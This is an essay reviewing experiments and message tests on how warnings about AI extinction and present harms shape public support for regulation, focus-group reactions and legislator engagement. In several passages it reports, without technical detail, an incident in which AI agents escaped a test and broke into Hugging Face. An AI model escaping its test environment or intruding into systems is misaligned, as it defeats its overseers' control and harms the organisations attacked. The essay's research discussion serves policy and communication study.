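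When experimenters made people more pessimistic about AI, support for rules rose only a little. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable had the strongest preference for safety over innovation. But the study measured those perceptions without changing them, so it does not show that making people see AI as risky would create the same preference.

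Even when support for AI regulation is too high to rise much further, supporters can come to feel more strongly about it. Two people who both tick "support" may differ greatly in whether they would base their vote on the issue. A frightening account could therefore turn quiet supporters into active ones without changing the results of a poll that measures only agreement.

Battiston and colleagues tested whether people would act by offering them real petitions on Change.org. About 43 percent said they would sign one, but only around 3 percent did. Overall, the political statements made people less willing to sign, by about 3 percentage points for the optimistic and balanced ones. Among those who did sign, 52 percent chose the balanced petition and 36 percent the pessimistic one. In two experiments on persuasion by chatbots, with nearly 18,000 people in total, the messages that most increased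 support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signatures. How much a message changes people's opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether it gets them to act.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The claim resembles the earlier complaint that grey goo took attention away from toxic particles, but researchers have tested the claim about AI on the public.

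Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories would differ in content but not tone. One group saw five stories about AI as a catastrophe for humanity, a second saw five about its present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. The control group saw none.

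The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing various harms. They then realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked about likelihood and impact separately. The third included all three questions.

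The catastrophe stories worked as intended. On a five-point scale they raised belief in AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these stories distracted people, ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen at the same time. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

- **Capability:** a rise of 0.18 out of 5 in the first experiment and a less certain rise of 0.12 in the third.
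- **Likelihood within ten years:** a rise of 0.36 out of 10 in the second experiment, which could be due to chance given the number of tests, and almost no change in the third.
- **Impact if it happened:** a fall of 0.42 out of 10 in the second experiment and a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 in the third.

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if nothing had any effect. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its results are compatible with a true drop of about 0.2 at most, which is too small to suggest that people had forgotten about bias and job losses. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

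This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence that it doesn't draw attention away from them, because people can rate many problems as serious and have time for only a few. A stricter test would make them choose, perhaps by dividing a fixed budget among AI's dangers. Hoes and Gilardi included some rankings, a petition and questions on support for AI governance, but their article reports only the ratings. They also chose the stories by type of risk and did not vary the imagery, so their results can't show whether a headline about Frankenstein would distract people more than a sober one.

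In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes drew the suitably limited conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The critics were also concerned that ministers with limited time and research funders with limited money could neglect present harms even if the public did not.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this version of the distraction argument into three claims: politicians are focusing on future AI, talk of extinction is the reason, and their focus takes attention away from present harms. The analysis found little support for the argument, since attention to present harms held steady or even grew as talk of extinction spread. This is evidence against a large distraction effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because attention to present harms might otherwise have grown faster.

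The question remains open for institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and others that influential policy agendas overlook documented harms. The review suggests that language about minds and agents could contribute to this by making speculative dangers vivid, but notes that nobody has shown that it does. An experiment on newspaper readers can't settle this, so researchers would need to track institutions' budgets, hearings and staff time.

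### One message, once, without a reply

In real politics, opponents respond to warnings about AI. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, support for AI averaged 2.55 among people who read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence, close to the 2.50 among people who read neither. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points compared with no statement, a smaller increase than the pessimistic statement produced. A reply may therefore reduce the effect of a warning without cancelling it.

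The first AI Impacts poll showed counter-arguments underneath each argument for AI risk. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When the group removed the counter-arguments and polled 500 people, more raised their estimates than lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The first poll had only 40 people and the group did not randomly assign the counter-arguments, so the comparison does not establish that they caused the difference. Still, an experiment that leaves out counter-arguments may get even the direction of the effect wrong.

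A longer debate can leave people more worried. On 11 March 2026, researchers surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. But people who attend such an event are unusual, as their starting estimate shows, and there was no control group. The researchers asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, but not which rules people wanted.

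Participants in these experiments mostly spent a minute or two with a single text, while a newspaper reader in late 2026 might have seen dozens of alarming stories. Repeated exposure could have a larger effect than any experiment has found, or people could get used to it. Video might also have a larger effect than text. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered for June 2026, uses videos and includes an index of support for AI regulation among its outcomes.

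The researchers mostly measured opinions minutes after the message, when people still remembered it and could probably guess the study's purpose. Druckman and Bolsen contacted some of their Chicago voters again, which shows that follow-up is possible. If support for regulation rises by 0.12 on the day and returns to normal within a week, a campaign would have to keep paying to repeat the message, because a legislature usually takes much longer than a week to pass a law.

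## Tests of which AI messages lead people to demand rules

Campaigners want to know which warnings about AI will make people sign a petition, write to a representative or vote on the issue, so several organisations have tested messages against one another. Most of these organisations advise campaigners not to lead with extinction, or to avoid apocalyptic language and language that makes AI sound human altogether, but the tests support only part of this advice.

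### Eighteen messages on six themes

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI rules, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It wanted to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

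Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and people picked the most and the least compelling. After 15 questions, a typical person had seen each message about three times. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes it easier to tell the messages apart than asking people to rate them one at a time, because people often give nearly all of them high marks.

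Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. All three messages about children scored about the same, so their success probably had more to do with the subject than the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. Those about existential risk came last.

Three messages per theme is a small sample. A single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate their result for existential risk when they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". By their own account, it was worst or second-worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

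A ranking like this can't show that talk of extinction lowers support, because everyone in the survey saw a message. If a message about extinction persuaded 5 people in 100 to sign a petition and every other message persuaded 8, the extinction message would rank last even though it increased signatures. In Johanna Roniger's experiment, which had a control group, a fearful article about extinction raised support for a federal regulator.

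The survey also asked people to judge what would move them, which they may not know. It did not ask what they would demand. Someone moved by a message about jobs might write to a representative about retraining rather than safety tests, or might not write at all. In Seismic's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

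### Extinction warnings after the Hugging Face break-in

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings had failed to build a movement. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when experts signed a public statement on the risk. But searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old boy who had been talking to a chatbot.

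Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. They still suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

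Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a rough test from two rounds of focus groups, in which people reacted to scripted messages about AI. In late July 2026, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, participants instead heard how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Most had not known about the incident, many were horrified, and warnings about future dangers no longer struck them as fearmongering.

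The lack of a precedent is the most convincing of the three explanations, because in three weeks people learned of a real case but did not become less afraid of death or better at understanding exponential growth. Unlike the other two, it can also change suddenly. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they think affected the public partly because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

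This is weak evidence, since focus groups are too small to give reliable percentages and Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. In the August version, Engagious also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like a story about supervillains. The comparison did no obvious harm here, perhaps because it came with a real event, but Engagious would have to test a script without the comparison to find out whether it helped.

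In the July round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not catastrophic risks worried them. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation", which may help explain why the polls of September and October 2026 found more support for safety standards than for regulation in general.

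*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a British trial in which extinction again came last. The research group Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Jobs had come first in the American ranking, so the order seems to depend on the country, the date or the method.

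The essay also compares a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition is much easier than marching, but hundreds of American community groups are now fighting data centres, and no campaign about extinction has a comparable following.

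The events of 2026 are therefore consistent with the modest version of Seismic's claim, that warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement by themselves. AI rose quickly up the list of Americans' priorities that year, but jobs and data centres were also in the news, so the warnings may not have caused the rise alone. The stronger version, that most people can't engage with such a warning, now looks wrong.

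### Does talk of doom make people give up?

The FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on language, has a different objection to frightening talk. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, its head, Kendall-Taylor (2026), argues that promises of utopia and threats of apocalypse both make the future of AI seem inevitable, so trying to stop it seems pointless. He gives the example of a senator who compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream.

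Kendall-Taylor also objects to describing AI as if it were human. When policymakers talked about the agents that attacked Hugging Face like characters from *Terminator 2*, he writes, they encouraged people to think about keeping the agents out or punishing them. He wants people to think about the companies that built the agents. The effect he describes is plausible, since people in the crime experiments who imagined a beast wanted to catch and cage it.

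He says his team found that supporters of regulation often undermine demand for it by the way they talk. The FrameWorks Institute set out its advice in March 2026 in a guide, *Framing the Social Implications of AI*. In May it published the methods behind that advice, including the full text of every message it had tested.

The main evidence comes from three waves of online experiments with 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. People read one of 32 short messages or, in the control group, nothing. The messages defined AI, explained how biased data leads to biased results, or appealed to values such as fairness and justice. Several used metaphors, describing AI as an echo or an amplifier of society's biases. None mentioned extinction, a takeover or a monster, or described AI as humanlike, so the institute did not test the language that Kendall-Taylor blames. The experiments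 also ended before the public statement on extinction in May 2023, and well before AI agents were attacking companies.

The researchers asked the right questions for a study of fatalism. They measured how confident people were that government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI, and how much they supported policies such as independent audits and a new federal commission. But the four graphs that FrameWorks Institute published to support its recommendations omit both results and show only what people believed about AI. For example, explaining how people build and run AI systems reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 to 6 percent compared with the control group. That is a reason to mention the people who make AI, but it doesn't show that mentioning them increases demand for rules or that apocalyptic language reduces it.

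The interviews and focus groups come closer to the subject of doom. FrameWorks Institute reports that some participants who had thought AI might one day "take over" seemed reassured when they learned that it is not conscious. The institute counts this as a success because it wanted people to think about bias and discrimination instead, but it is a serious drawback for someone campaigning against catastrophic risk.

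The reassurance is also mistaken, because a machine doesn't need to be conscious to do harm. The broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* doesn't need feelings to flood the house, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because of what they did, whether or not they experienced anything. Campaigners can truthfully say that people make AI and can regulate it, without suggesting that AI is therefore under control.

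Fatalism remains a reasonable worry, but there is little evidence of it in the case of AI. Roniger found no sign of it in an experiment, and neither did Jones and Paris in their experiments with dystopian stories. The liberals in the Engagious groups did doubt that rules would work, but they worried that companies would ignore the rules and governments would enforce them badly. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. A campaigner could answer her by explaining how enforcement would work, but describing AI more gently would not address her concern.

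### Blaming "Dr. AI" or the company

Kendall-Taylor's point about hiding the makers is easier to test than his point about fatalism. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave University of South Carolina students a short story about Dr. AI, a medical chatbot whose advice for treating a common cold put several people in hospital and killed one.

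Each student read one of two versions. In one, Dr. AI was an agent that "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, it was an instrument that a company had created, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. Petersen and Almor analysed answers from 122 students.

| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
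|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording made almost no difference to these averages, and the company received slightly more blame when the wording made the AI the agent. The sample was too small to rule out a true fall of about 5 points in the responsibility assigned to the company, or a rise of about 11.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that the agent wording made people hold the company less responsible. The shift appears only in a statistical model that accounts for the students' experience with AI. In that model, the wording led less experienced students to blame the AI more, and it reduced blame of the company most strongly among more experienced students. Petersen and Almor also claim that it reduced blame of the company at every level of experience, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. When a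 model allows an effect to vary with experience, its "main effect" usually applies only to people at one level of experience.

The experience scale is another reason for caution. Half the students rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or lower, so the "more experienced" group included few people who knew much about AI. A larger experiment should recruit more of them.

People in both groups blamed the company far more than the AI. This may be partly because both versions ended with families preparing to sue the company, which reminded readers whom to blame. Headlines about rogue agents usually don't include such a reminder. The word "agent" is also much milder than "monster", and nobody has tested whether calling an AI a monster shifts blame away from its maker. Campaigners can avoid that risk by naming the company in the same sentence. Courts can also reject the excuse, as when Air Canada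 denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer and lost.

### Stories for legislators

Researchers have also tested AI messages on legislators. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between America and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended an online seminar about AI.

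Legislators who received a story engaged about 30 percent more than the control group, and expert information raised engagement no more than stories did. Legislators were as interested in social and ethical subjects as in economic ones, regardless of party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to respond.

Clicking on a link takes far less commitment than voting for a bill, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. But it measured the behavior of real legislators, which hardly any other study of AI messages has done. The results suggest that a campaigner can interest a legislator with the story of one man's wrongful arrest. They provide no evidence about the effect of Frankenstein comparisons, because the stories were all about real people and countries.

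### The message about jobs, two months later

A year before the Seismic survey in which jobs came first, Battiston and colleagues tested a fictional politician's warning about job losses against a control group. The warning increased demand for intervention and raised the share of people who mentioned job losses in their reasons by 12.1 percentage points.

The warning most clearly affected people who did not already agree with it. Those who had been optimistic about AI became more concerned about job losses. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention among people who had been pessimistic. In Druckman and Bolsen's experiment on carbon nanotubes, by contrast, voters tended to read new findings as support for what they already believed. The results may differ because opinions on AI were less settled in 2024, or because people accept a politician's general forecast more easily than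 a particular research finding.

The warning did not make people reliably more willing to sign a petition. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups, either in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. In the meantime, people had heard a lot of other political news, including Donald Trump's election win and the collapse of the German government, but campaigners always have to compete with other news. If the effect of the top theme in Seismic's ranking fades this quickly after one reading, repeating a message may matter more than choosing the best one.

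The two research teams that offered people real petitions also got different results on emotion. In the Social Change Lab trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Battiston and colleagues found that the balanced petition collected the most signatures, even though people associated it with anger and fear less than they did the other petitions. Neither result shows what would happen if a campaigner made people angry, because angry people may already have been the most committed.

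### The case for naming the danger anyway

There are good arguments for campaigners to talk about extinction even if the rankings are right and it is the least persuasive topic.

People tend to get rules for the problem they complained about. Parents who are angry about chatbots may win age limits, which do nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping a test. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns on everyday harms could get no further than such measures. They hope that anger over a suicide linked to a chatbot will instead lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help against larger dangers. That could happen, but somebody would have to explain to legislators why the tests should look for more than harm to children, which would mean raising the larger dangers that the campaign had avoided mentioning.

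Honesty is another. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about electricity bills is concealing the reason for the campaign. Many safety advocates have already published their views, so opponents will probably find out and can then accuse the whole campaign of having a hidden agenda. Even if nobody finds out, citizens can't properly decide how much to give up for safety if the people who know most about the danger keep quiet about it.

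Naming the danger may also work better on some audiences than the public rankings suggest. The entrepreneur's essay says ControlAI, a campaign group that warns openly about extinction, used a team of three to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. The essay doesn't say how many would have agreed to a request that didn't mention extinction.

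Explaining the danger at more length may also raise support for regulation. Wilson reports a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation, and 52 percent were more concerned about catastrophe. The pilot was small, but its participants read an explanation, whereas people in the Seismic survey compared a short message with three others.

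People who disagree with a warning may still support the rules that go with it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines objections to the 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It notes that people who reject such comparisons might still support action to reduce the risk. The comparison might also provoke a backlash among people who care more about the other threats, though the data did not clearly show one.

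The best reply to all this is that nobody hears an honest explanation if the opening sentence loses the audience. But this is an argument about the order of messages, as the title of the entrepreneur's essay implies, and the entrepreneur wants work on catastrophic risk to continue. The script that Engagious recommends begins with present harms such as lost jobs, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in and the possibility of catastrophe, and ends with specific rules, so a campaigner who follows it hides nothing. The two sides conflict only where there is room for a single sentence, as on a placard. Even there, a true sentence about a nearer harm is not dishonest if the campaign states its larger fear openly elsewhere.

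An honest campaigner who believes that AI could kill everyone should say so, explain how, and name the companies involved. They can do this without calling AI a monster, which adds no information about the danger.
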